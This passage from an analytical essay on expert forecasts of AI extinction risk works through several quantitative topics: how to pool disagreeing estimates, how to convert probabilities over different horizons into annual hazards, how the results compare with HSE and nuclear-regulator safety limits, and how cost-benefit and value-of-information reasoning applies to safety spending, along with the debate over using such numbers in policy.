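| 80% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 16% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 0.35% |
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Trusting only the specialists in the tournament gives a risk estimate about seven times as high as trusting only the superforecasters. The groups' overall accuracy so far doesn't justify departing from equal weights, which put the risk at between 1 and 2 percent. An analyst could justify giving the specialists somewhat more weight if she thinks the questions about AI are more relevant than those about hydrogen.

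In the collaboration, the two extreme estimates differ by a factor of 167. The linear pool, a weighted average, stays high even when the sceptics get most of the weight, because a 20 percent estimate with a fifth of the weight adds 4 percentage points by itself. The sceptics would need more than 95 percent of the weight to bring the average below 1 percent, and the differences in accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions are far too small to justify that.

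## Time horizons: the same percentage over ten years and over a century

Everyone in the 2022 persuasion tournament forecast extinction from AI by the same date, 2100, so an analyst can compare the specialists' 3 percent directly with the superforecasters' 0.4 percent. People who give probabilities in public rarely use the same period; some use ten years, some use a century, and many don't specify one. Before comparing their numbers, a reader has to convert them to a common period, most simply a single year.

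### The annual hazard

The annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose it is 1 percent every year. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. The probability of a catastrophe within ten years is therefore 9.6 percent. This is slightly less than 10 percent because the 1 percent hazard applies in each year only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

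If the hazard is h in every year, the probability P of a catastrophe within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

and the hazard that corresponds to a given P is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the annual risk is constant, a 10 percent probability of catastrophe within ten years means a risk of 1.05 percent a year, since the tenth root of 0.90 is 0.9895. A 10 percent probability within a hundred years means a risk of 0.105 percent a year.

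| Forecast | Annual hazard | Within ten years at that hazard | Within a century at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% within ten years | 0.51% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 5% within a century | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% within a century | 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% |

A 5 percent chance of catastrophe in a decade means about five times as much risk per year as a 10 percent chance in a century, so the lower number can be more alarming. If the yearly risk stayed the same, 5 percent per decade would compound to about 40 percent over the century.

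Dividing the percentage by the number of years gives nearly the right constant annual risk when the percentage is small, but too low a figure when it is large. A 70 percent chance within three years is equivalent to 33 percent a year, while division gives 23 percent.

All these conversions assume that the hazard is constant. Without that assumption, a reader can only set limits on one probability from the other. An expert who puts the risk at 5 percent over the next decade must put it at 5 percent or more over the next century, while one who puts it at 10 percent over the century could put it anywhere from zero to 10 percent over the decade. These two experts might agree completely, if both expect half of the century's risk to fall in its first ten years.

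### Public statements converted to a yearly risk

Three probability estimates from people who work on AI safety circulated widely in September and October 2026. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who considers fears of extinction greatly exaggerated, lists them in a note to his essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He gives the time horizon and condition of each, which few news reports did.

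Hubinger's statement is the most complete. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post in full, including the words "within the next decade". He gave a lower limit rather than an estimate, so converting it to an annual probability also gives a lower limit, 1.05 percent.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure without a date. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he wrote that he believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. The hazard would be 6.7 percent a year if he meant within ten years, and 0.7 percent a year if he meant within a hundred.

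Irving attributes the danger mostly to what people do in the next few years to a decade, according to the Ukrainian site Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. The deaths could come later, if people build a system they can't control and it takes decades to do its damage. He also said he had once put the risk at "10 to 90 percent" and later decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of that range. His 50 percent therefore expresses how little he thinks anyone can know, and dividing it into yearly portions would imply a precision he disclaims.

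The third figure, 70 percent within three years, comes from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. According to *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, from the Hindi news site Aaj Tak, Williams wrote on social media that extinction was a very serious danger in the coming years unless governments regulated AI or the companies slowed down together. When asked for a percentage, he gave this figure for the case in which neither happens, and added that regulation and a joint slowdown were both still quite possible.

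His statement converts to 33 percent a year, but only for a world without regulation or a slowdown. His overall probability also depends on how likely he thinks that world is. If he gives that world a probability of one half and thinks there would be no danger otherwise, his overall probability is 35 percent over three years, or 13 percent a year. He gave no number for either assumption, so readers can't calculate his overall probability.

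Surveys usually have clearer deadlines. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts how likely it is that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, between 60 and 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate because too little is known. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They had chosen to work on existential risk, so their answers were likely to be high.

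Hinton has given much the same probability for several time horizons. Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*, reports his estimate as 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, while the BBC asked him about ten years.

| Who | Probability | Event | Horizon | Condition | Annual hazard if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or slowdown | 33% under that condition |
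| Chalmers professors | 60–80% | extinction or lasting loss of control | before 2050 | none | about 4–7%, counting from 2026 |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | over 1.05% |
| Hinton, to the BBC | about 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | about 1.05% |
| Hinton, elsewhere | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years | none | 0.35–0.74% |
| AI-safety leaders, median | 25% | extinction or disempowerment | before 2100 | none | 0.39% |
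| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | none | 0.05% |
| AI researchers in December 2024, median | 10% | extinction or disempowerment | none | none | can't be calculated |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies | none | none | can't be calculated |

Converting the estimates to yearly risks changes their order. The AI-safety leaders' 25 percent is two and a half times Hubinger's 10 percent, but their yearly risk is little more than a third of his. Unlike his, their estimate also covers futures in which people survive without power, so their yearly risk of extinction alone must be lower still.

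Someone who keeps a database of such estimates also warned, in a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, that most of them aren't directly comparable. One estimate he listed alongside the survey covered only the years before 2070 and only one kind of catastrophe. Both limits lowered the percentage, and a reader who saw only that number couldn't tell how much each had lowered it.

### Why the yearly risk may change

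A constant hazard suits a danger that stays about the same from year to year, such as a large earthquake in a region with many faults, but it poorly describes a danger from machines that nobody has built yet. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low, so his hazard must be well below 1.05 percent for 2026 and above it for some later years.

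How the risk is spread over the decade affects what a forecaster should think if nothing goes wrong for a while. If the hazard is constant, someone who gives 10 percent to ten years and gets safely through the first five should give 5.1 percent to the other five. If the hazard is instead 0.1 percent a year until 2031 and 2 percent a year after that, the ten-year total is still about 10 percent, but five safe years lower the remaining risk only to 9.6 percent. Reaching 2031 without a disaster would not count against this second forecast, because it puts nearly all the risk in the later years.

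The risk may be concentrated around one transition, such as the arrival of machines that can outperform people at everything. Suppose a forecaster is sure this will happen in 2050 and thinks only the three years starting in 2050 will be dangerous. If she puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, the constant-hazard formula converts this to 0.14 percent a year. Her actual hazard is zero before 2050, about 3.5 percent in each of the three dangerous years and zero afterward. A government that planned around 0.14 percent would underestimate the risk in those years by a factor of about 24.

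Real forecasters don't know the date, and their uncertainty can make a concentrated risk look steady. Suppose another forecaster thinks the transition is equally likely in each of the 40 years from 2031 to 2070, and that the year in which it happens will carry a 10 percent risk. In 2026, she would put the risk for each of those years at about 0.25 percent, which is a tenth of one fortieth. Her forecast looks like an earthquake forecast, although she expects one very dangerous year and 39 harmless ones. When the transition happens, she should raise her estimate for that year from 0.25 to 10 percent, and if the year passes safely, she should lower her estimate for later years to zero.

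Any constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain over an unlimited period. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability reaches 63 percent after a thousand years and 99.995 percent after ten thousand. AI Impacts' general question sets no deadline, so a researcher who takes it literally and answers 10 percent must believe that the hazard will eventually fall fast enough to give humanity a 90 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

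One such belief is that the hazard halves every decade, as people learn to control the technology. The hazard has to start at about 0.53 percent a year for the total risk to be 10 percent. Half of that risk then falls in the first ten years, and all but a thousandth of it in the first hundred. This researcher could answer 10 percent both for "ever" and for "within the next 100 years" without contradicting herself.

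### Averaging experts who expect different hazards

A combined hazard can fall over time even if every expert thinks the hazard is constant. Suppose one expert puts it at 2 percent a year and another at 0.02 percent, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. For the first year, her estimate is the average, 1.01 percent. If the year passes safely, she should trust the second expert slightly more, because a safe year was slightly more likely if he is right.

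After a century of survival, the difference is large. The first expert gave such a century a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent, and the second gave it 98 percent. The analyst should shift the weights in proportion, which leaves the first expert with 12 percent:

0.12 × 2% + 0.88 × 0.02% ≈ 0.26% a year

| Years survived | Weight on the expert at 2% | Combined hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.01% |
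| 10 | 45% | 0.91% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.26% |

The combined hazard falls in this example because the analyst has learned which expert was probably right, not because the world has become safer. The same reasoning applies to a single person who can't decide between two theories, and Irving's range of 10 to 90 percent suggests that he may be in that position.

An analyst who wants the risk over a century should therefore average the experts' probabilities for the century, not their annual hazards. The first expert's probability is 87 percent and the second's is 2 percent, so the average is 44 percent. Averaging the hazards first and applying the result, 1.01 percent, every year for a century would give 64 percent, because it ignores that each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower hazard.

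Averaging log-odds causes a different problem, because the result depends on whether she pools probabilities for the century or for each year. Pooling the two probabilities for the century gives 27 percent. Pooling the yearly hazards gives 0.2 percent a year, which comes to 18 percent over the century. The logarithmic pool also gave inconsistent totals when a survey divided a catastrophe into causes, and dividing it into years has a similar effect. The linear pool gives the same answer for the century either way, provided that she updates the weights each year.

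### Whether people take the horizon into account

These calculations are of little use if survey respondents ignore the deadline. AI Impacts' 2023 survey allows a test, because only some of the researchers saw the words "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 percent both with and without that deadline, and a mean of 14.4 percent with it and 16.2 percent without it.

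The deadline may have had no effect. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 1.8 points or more about one time in ten. If the means are exactly right, the researchers place 89 percent of the total risk in the coming century.

One explanation is horizon neglect. A researcher may have a rough sense that AI is dangerous, attach 5 percent to it and give that number in answer to any question about the subject. Nothing in the question prompts her to think about the 22nd century, and she may read "within the next 100 years" as "in the foreseeable future", which is what she already had in mind.

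The other explanation is that the researchers expect the danger to come early, as in the example of a hazard that halves every decade. Their technology forecasts give this some support. The hundred years ran until 2123, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median respondent also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after machines reached that level. If the danger comes from such machines, most of it falls before 2123.

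But the combined forecast for the automation of every occupation, rather than every task, reached 50 percent only in 2116. If the danger begins when every occupation is automated, nearly half of the risk should come after the deadline, and the answers with a deadline should have been far lower than those without one.

A century is too long a deadline to distinguish between these explanations. A better experiment would randomly assign people a deadline of 10, 30 or 100 years, or no deadline. The researchers gave only a 10 percent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would be feasible by 2027, so someone who ties the danger to those machines should give a much lower probability for ten years than for a hundred. If the median for ten years were also 5 percent, neglect of the deadline would be the more likely explanation.

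Hinton has also given similar percentages for different periods, calling 10 percent in ten years "not an unreasonable estimate" and putting the risk over 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. If the yearly risk is constant, 10 percent in ten years becomes 27 percent in 30. To hold both views, he must expect the yearly risk to fall by more than two fifths after the first decade, or to zero if he prefers the bottom of his range. He may expect this because he thinks people will either have learned to control AI by then or have lost the chance. Or he may simply think of 10 percent as a suitable number for a serious risk that nobody can measure.

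### Panels that forecast several dates

The deadline is harder to ignore when people see several at once. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years, and the panel gave figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Greek site Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, reports the overall medians. The institute reports the experts' medians for worlds in which AI progresses slowly or rapidly until 2030.

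The hazard for a later period is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened before the period starts. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, so the chance of getting through the 20 years in between is 0.98 / 0.997, or 0.983. The 20th root of that, 0.99914, is the chance of getting through a single year, so the hazard is about 0.09 percent a year. The table treats each date as the end of that year.

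| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The panel's experts gave higher probabilities for longer horizons, with a median for 2100 that was 17 times their median for 2030. This doesn't refute neglect of the horizon in ordinary surveys, because someone who fills in three dates side by side can see that the number for 2100 has to be the largest. She might give the same number for each date if she were asked about them separately.

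The experts' hazard hardly changes over the century, so the constant-hazard assumption fits their medians well, but this doesn't show that they expect a steady danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2050. If individual experts were unsure of that date by decades in either direction, their hazard would look almost flat even if they expected the danger to last only a few years.

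The rapid-progress scenario is a better test because it removes most of the uncertainty about when advanced AI arrives. It assumes that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert still places half of the 10 percent after 2050, at least 20 years after such machines arrive. If the danger were concentrated in the first few years after their arrival, nearly all of it should fall before 2050. The yearly risk does fall in this scenario, but only by about half.

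These medians are therefore evidence against a brief period of danger, but not strong evidence, because the median for each date may come from a different panelist. Some panelists may place all the risk in the 2030s while others expect it to build up slowly, and the three medians would show neither pattern. The institute could settle this by publishing each panelist's forecasts for all three dates.

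The apparent effect of faster progress also depends on the date chosen. The institute's headline is that a catastrophe is about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5.

Forecasts of smaller disasters fit a constant hazard surprisingly well. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A constant hazard of 3.9 percent a year would produce that figure. If such an event happens by then, this hazard implies an even chance that the first one comes by late 2035 and a one-in-four chance by late 2030. The panel's dates for those same chances were 2035 and 2031. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which require no new kind of machine, so there is less reason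 to expect the risk to be concentrated in one period.

Hubinger's forecast conflicts with the panel's however the risk is spread over time. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050, which would include extinction by 2036, so Hubinger's probability of extinction in the next decade is at least five times the median expert's.

The AI-made forecasts that Harford describes are harder to use because he gives only upper limits for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, 0.5 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. If the actual forecasts were just below those limits, the yearly hazard would roughly double after 2030, from 0.12 to 0.23 percent. If they were 0.4 and 2 percent, it would fall slightly. The same forecasts put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050, or 0.37 percent a year, so AI accounts for less than three fifths of the total.

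Nuclear war is a useful comparison because the weapons already exist. In a 2024 nuclear risk study by the institute behind the AI panel, the median specialist gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. Over 21 years, these are yearly hazards of 0.24 and 0.05 percent. The specialists' yearly figure is about three times the AI experts' figure for the years to 2050, but the death threshold in the AI question is about 80 times as high.

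A constant hazard is easier to defend here than for AI because the danger comes from recurring crises, although the hazard rises during each one and depends on how many weapons countries keep. It can also be checked against the record. The chance of eighty years without such a war is 82 percent at 0.24 percent a year and 96 percent at 0.05 percent a year. The peace since 1945 therefore favors the superforecasters' lower rate by a ratio of only about 1.2.

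## When such a number justifies alarm or action

Once a forecast is in yearly terms, a reader can compare it with the limits that regulators set on risks from other sources, such as chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The comparison shows how alarming the risk would be if the forecast were right. To decide what to do, the reader also needs to know what a response would cost and how much of the risk it would remove.

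### Limits for factories and reactors

Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk as unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE calls the risk "broadly acceptable" and rarely asks for more precautions. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if those responsible reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

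Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly chance of dying from it equals the yearly chance of extinction. The table uses a constant yearly risk within each period. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, it uses only the minimum death toll, one person in ten.

| Forecast | Each person's yearly risk | Compared with the public limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction, over 10% within ten years | over 1 in 95 | over 100 times |
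| Specialists, 2022 tournament: extinction, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| Experts, 2026 panel: over a tenth of humanity dies, 2031–2050 | at least 1 in 11,600 | at least 0.9 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament: extinction, 0.4% by 2100 | 1 in 19,500 | 0.5 times |

A constant risk at the public limit adds up to 1 percent over a century, so forecasts of 5 and 10 percent within a century are five and ten times that. Hubinger's forecast would roughly double the average person's annual risk of dying from all causes, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime.

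These limits ignore how many people die together, so HSE has a separate limit for accidents at a single industrial site. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extends the limit to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. By that rule, an accident that killed 8 billion people would have to happen less than once in 800 billion years. The risk from asteroids alone exceeds this limit, since the one that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' time did so 66 million years ago. HSE warns that its limit for multiple deaths may not suit even a burst dam, so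 the limit can't be used to decide what risk of extinction is tolerable.

According to NRC (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for core damage, meaning serious damage to a reactor's fuel, is at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Core damage need not kill anyone, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material. The commission also proposed limiting the "overall mean frequency" of a large release of radioactive material to 1 in a million per reactor-year. The core-damage goal is subordinate to the commission's public health goals, and NRC staff use the safety goals to write general rules rather than to license particular plants.

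Regulators designed these limits for probabilities based on much more data. HSE can count deaths at work. In 1999–2000, one in 21,438 British construction workers died this way. Core damage is too rare to count, so engineers calculate its probability from a model of how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators might fail. Many of these parts have their own failure records, and engineers can check the result against the accidents that occur. If 100 reactors all meet the goal exactly, they should average one core-damage accident in a century. Three accidents in 30 years would be very strong evidence that the model is wrong.

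Some official figures are upper bounds rather than best guesses. Teaching material from the Open University explains that when a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, the actual risk is probably lower and could be zero. Hubinger's 10 percent is not based on failure records or a tested model. Comparing it with HSE's limit shows how serious the risk would be if he were right, but it is not evidence that he is right.

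### A panel's 10 percent within five years

The best-known attempt to apply such a standard to AI is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and included researchers, policy advisers and risk specialists. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

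Participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. Without additional measures, participants gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

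| Risk | Catastrophe without additional measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" covered much more than extinction. An outcome qualified if it involved more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a worldwide collapse of democracy, or a global loss of privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the thresholds may not be equally serious. The averages don't show how much of the 21.5 percent refers to mass death.

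This breadth helps explain why the figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. But the same panel's forecast for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage implies a probability of about 18 percent over five years, if the risk stays constant over time.

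Adding up the 18 risks would also be wrong, because one event could fall under several headings. An AI-designed virus, for example, counts both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high.

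Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for managing risk. They cite two documents for this, both about the safety of American dams. The Australian news site IDM repeated the claim without mentioning dams. Elsewhere in the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a "descriptive reference level" for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

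HSE's limits support calling some of these catastrophes intolerable. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If the event were an accident that killed a million people, that would be about 100 times the frequency HSE allows for an accident that kills 50. But the average person's yearly risk of dying in it would be only about 1 in 380,000, well within the range HSE considers tolerable. Neither limit applies to a purely financial loss of $100 billion. The study is good evidence that these specialists expect serious harm soon, but calling that harm intolerable requires a separate argument for each kind of harm.

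### Whether 5 and 10 percent call for the same response

One common argument avoids the need for a precise number. It holds that extinction would be so bad that a 5 percent chance and a 10 percent chance call for the same response. The argument needs four premises:

- The loss would be vast.
- Its probability is not negligible.
- The right response depends on the loss multiplied by its probability.
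- The same response is best at 5 percent as at 10.

Even a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. Some people also count the value of everyone who might have been born. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. If the loss from extinction is infinite, a chance of one in a trillion calls for the same response as 10 percent, so no survey could change the decision. The expected-loss argument is more persuasive when it counts only people now alive.

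The second premise would also hold if the forecast changed a lot. HSE's "broadly acceptable" level is 1 in a million a year. The superforecasters' 0.4 percent by 2100 averages about 50 in a million a year, or 50 times that level. Someone who rejects the premise therefore has to argue that the forecasts are far too high or meaningless.

Multiplying probability by loss is standard in cost-benefit analysis, but HSE departs from it in ways that favor safety. It forbids some risks however large their benefits, and it can require a company to spend more on a precaution than it is worth on average. But HSE also recognizes that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on preventing them.

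The claim that the same response is best at both probabilities depends on what the response costs. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that price, the lives of Britain's roughly 70 million people are worth £115.5 trillion. Suppose that a system of safety tests would remove one thousandth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. The tests are worth paying for if the risk is above a break-even probability:

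break-even probability = cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

| Cost of the tests | Break-even probability | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 0.9% | pay | pay |
| £8 billion | 6.9% | don't pay | pay |
| £50 billion | 43% | don't pay | don't pay |

The factor of two changes the decision only if the tests cost between about £5.8 billion and £11.6 billion. Outside that range, the argument's conclusion holds and the same response suits both probabilities, though at £50 billion that response is to do nothing. HSE's withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that companies facing the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the expected benefit. That would raise the range to between £58 billion and £116 billion, but would not eliminate it.

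The factor of two matters more to a government choosing how much to spend on safety than to a regulator who has to meet a fixed limit. If each doubling of the safety budget removes the same additional share of the risk, the best budget is proportional to the probability, so a government that puts the risk at 10 percent should spend twice as much as one that puts it at 5 percent. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would have to cut a ten-year risk of 10 percent by a factor of about 105, or a ten-year risk of 5 percent by a factor of about 51, and either would require drastic measures.

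Uncertainty about whether a measure works often matters more than the gap between 5 and 10 percent. If the tests removed one hundredth of the risk instead of one thousandth, even the £50 billion version would be worth paying for at either probability. If the tests made the catastrophe more likely, they would not be justified at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk in this way.

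### What disagreement adds

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion and a $60 billion safeguard would certainly prevent it. All five experts on the agreed panel put the probability of the catastrophe at 10 percent. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the government should buy the safeguard.

Now suppose the experts belong to two camps, one estimating 1 percent and the other 19 percent, and the government thinks each is equally likely to be right. The mean is still 10 percent and the expected loss is still $100 billion, so if the government has to decide today, it should still buy the safeguard.

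If the government can wait, research into which camp is right may save money. Suppose a study could settle the question with certainty, and each camp is equally likely to be right. If the study supported the 1 percent camp, the government would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $10 billion. If it supported the 19 percent camp, the government would pay $60 billion for the safeguard. The average cost is $35 billion, compared with $60 billion without the study, so the study is worth up to $25 billion, an amount economists call the value of information.

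Real studies can be wrong. If this one is right 80 percent of the time and supports the 1 percent camp, the government should put the risk at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.6 percent. It would then skip the safeguard and face an expected loss of $46 billion.

| How often the study is right | Average cost of the best decision | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $60 billion | nothing |
| 80% | $53 billion | $7 billion |
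| 90% | $44 billion | $16 billion |
| 100% | $35 billion | $25 billion |

A study that is right 70 percent of the time would not help with this decision, because the government should buy the safeguard whatever the result. A finding in favor of the 1 percent camp would lower the estimated risk only to 6.4 percent, still above the break-even probability of 6 percent.

Sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one point of the 20-point gap between their probabilities. This is discouraging, because research that shifts probabilities so little is useful only for decisions where the reasons for and against acting are already nearly balanced.

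Waiting is also risky, because the catastrophe might happen before the study is finished. In this example, if more than about 28 percent of the total risk falls in the waiting period, the government should buy the safeguard immediately, even if the study would be perfect.

Research can also be valuable when the panel agrees. All five experts might say 10 percent because they expect next year's experiments to move their estimates to either 1 or 19 percent. Those experiments would then be worth $25 billion. Disagreement is a sign that research might change the decision, but an analyst also has to ask how far each expert expects her own estimate to move.

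### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

All these calculations take the experts' probabilities as inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who republished their essay in 2026, think governments should not use these probabilities to make policy at all, though they don't object to forecasting for research or private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, the companies that lose money can reasonably ask where the 10 percent came from.

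They see three ways to answer, and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI. One is to point to similar past cases, as a car insurer does with accident records. But records of animal extinctions or the industrial revolution give no information about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

Alternatively, the forecaster could calculate the probability from a model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and politics, for which no one has a comparable model.

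Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1 percent. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score to have a 95 percent chance of ranking the first forecaster higher.

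This calculation overstates the problem because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about a hundred thousand are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand are enough. Organisers could collect that many, so the bias is detectable in principle. But the questions would still be about events other than extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that skill at forecasting those events may not carry over to extinction remains strong.

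They also think the numbers are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because forecasters who give zero probability to an event that then happens receive an infinite penalty. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers take only a vague fear from them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15 percent.

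### Replies, and ranges of probabilities

One reply is that governments already act on judgement when they lack data. HSE tells its staff to use the best available scientific advice where evidence is missing, and warns them against "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse not to decide. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at Metaculus, gives the example of nuclear escalation. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge which actions would make their use more likely.

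The response also defends forecasts that change over time. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 percent. They raised it to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th. This shows that forecasters can combine conflicting news sensibly when they have it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much evidence about AI extinction exists for forecasters to respond to.

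A stronger reply is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but "negligible" is a vague forecast, as the Metaculus response points out. In the safety-test example, a minister who rejects the £8 billion version as too expensive is acting as if the probability of extinction were below 6.9 percent. She may be right, but she too should give the public a reason.

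Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle for a ban on open models, but a much weaker objection to measures that restrict hardly anyone, such as paying for safety research. It also doesn't show that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, noted that if the forecasts are unreliable, a good policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high.

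A government can avoid false precision by using a range of probabilities. The middle half of AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave answers between about 1 and 25 percent. The safety tests are worth £1.2 billion at 1 percent and £29 billion at 25 percent. The government should therefore pay for them if they cost less than £1.2 billion, and should not if they cost more than £29 billion, whichever probability in the range is right.

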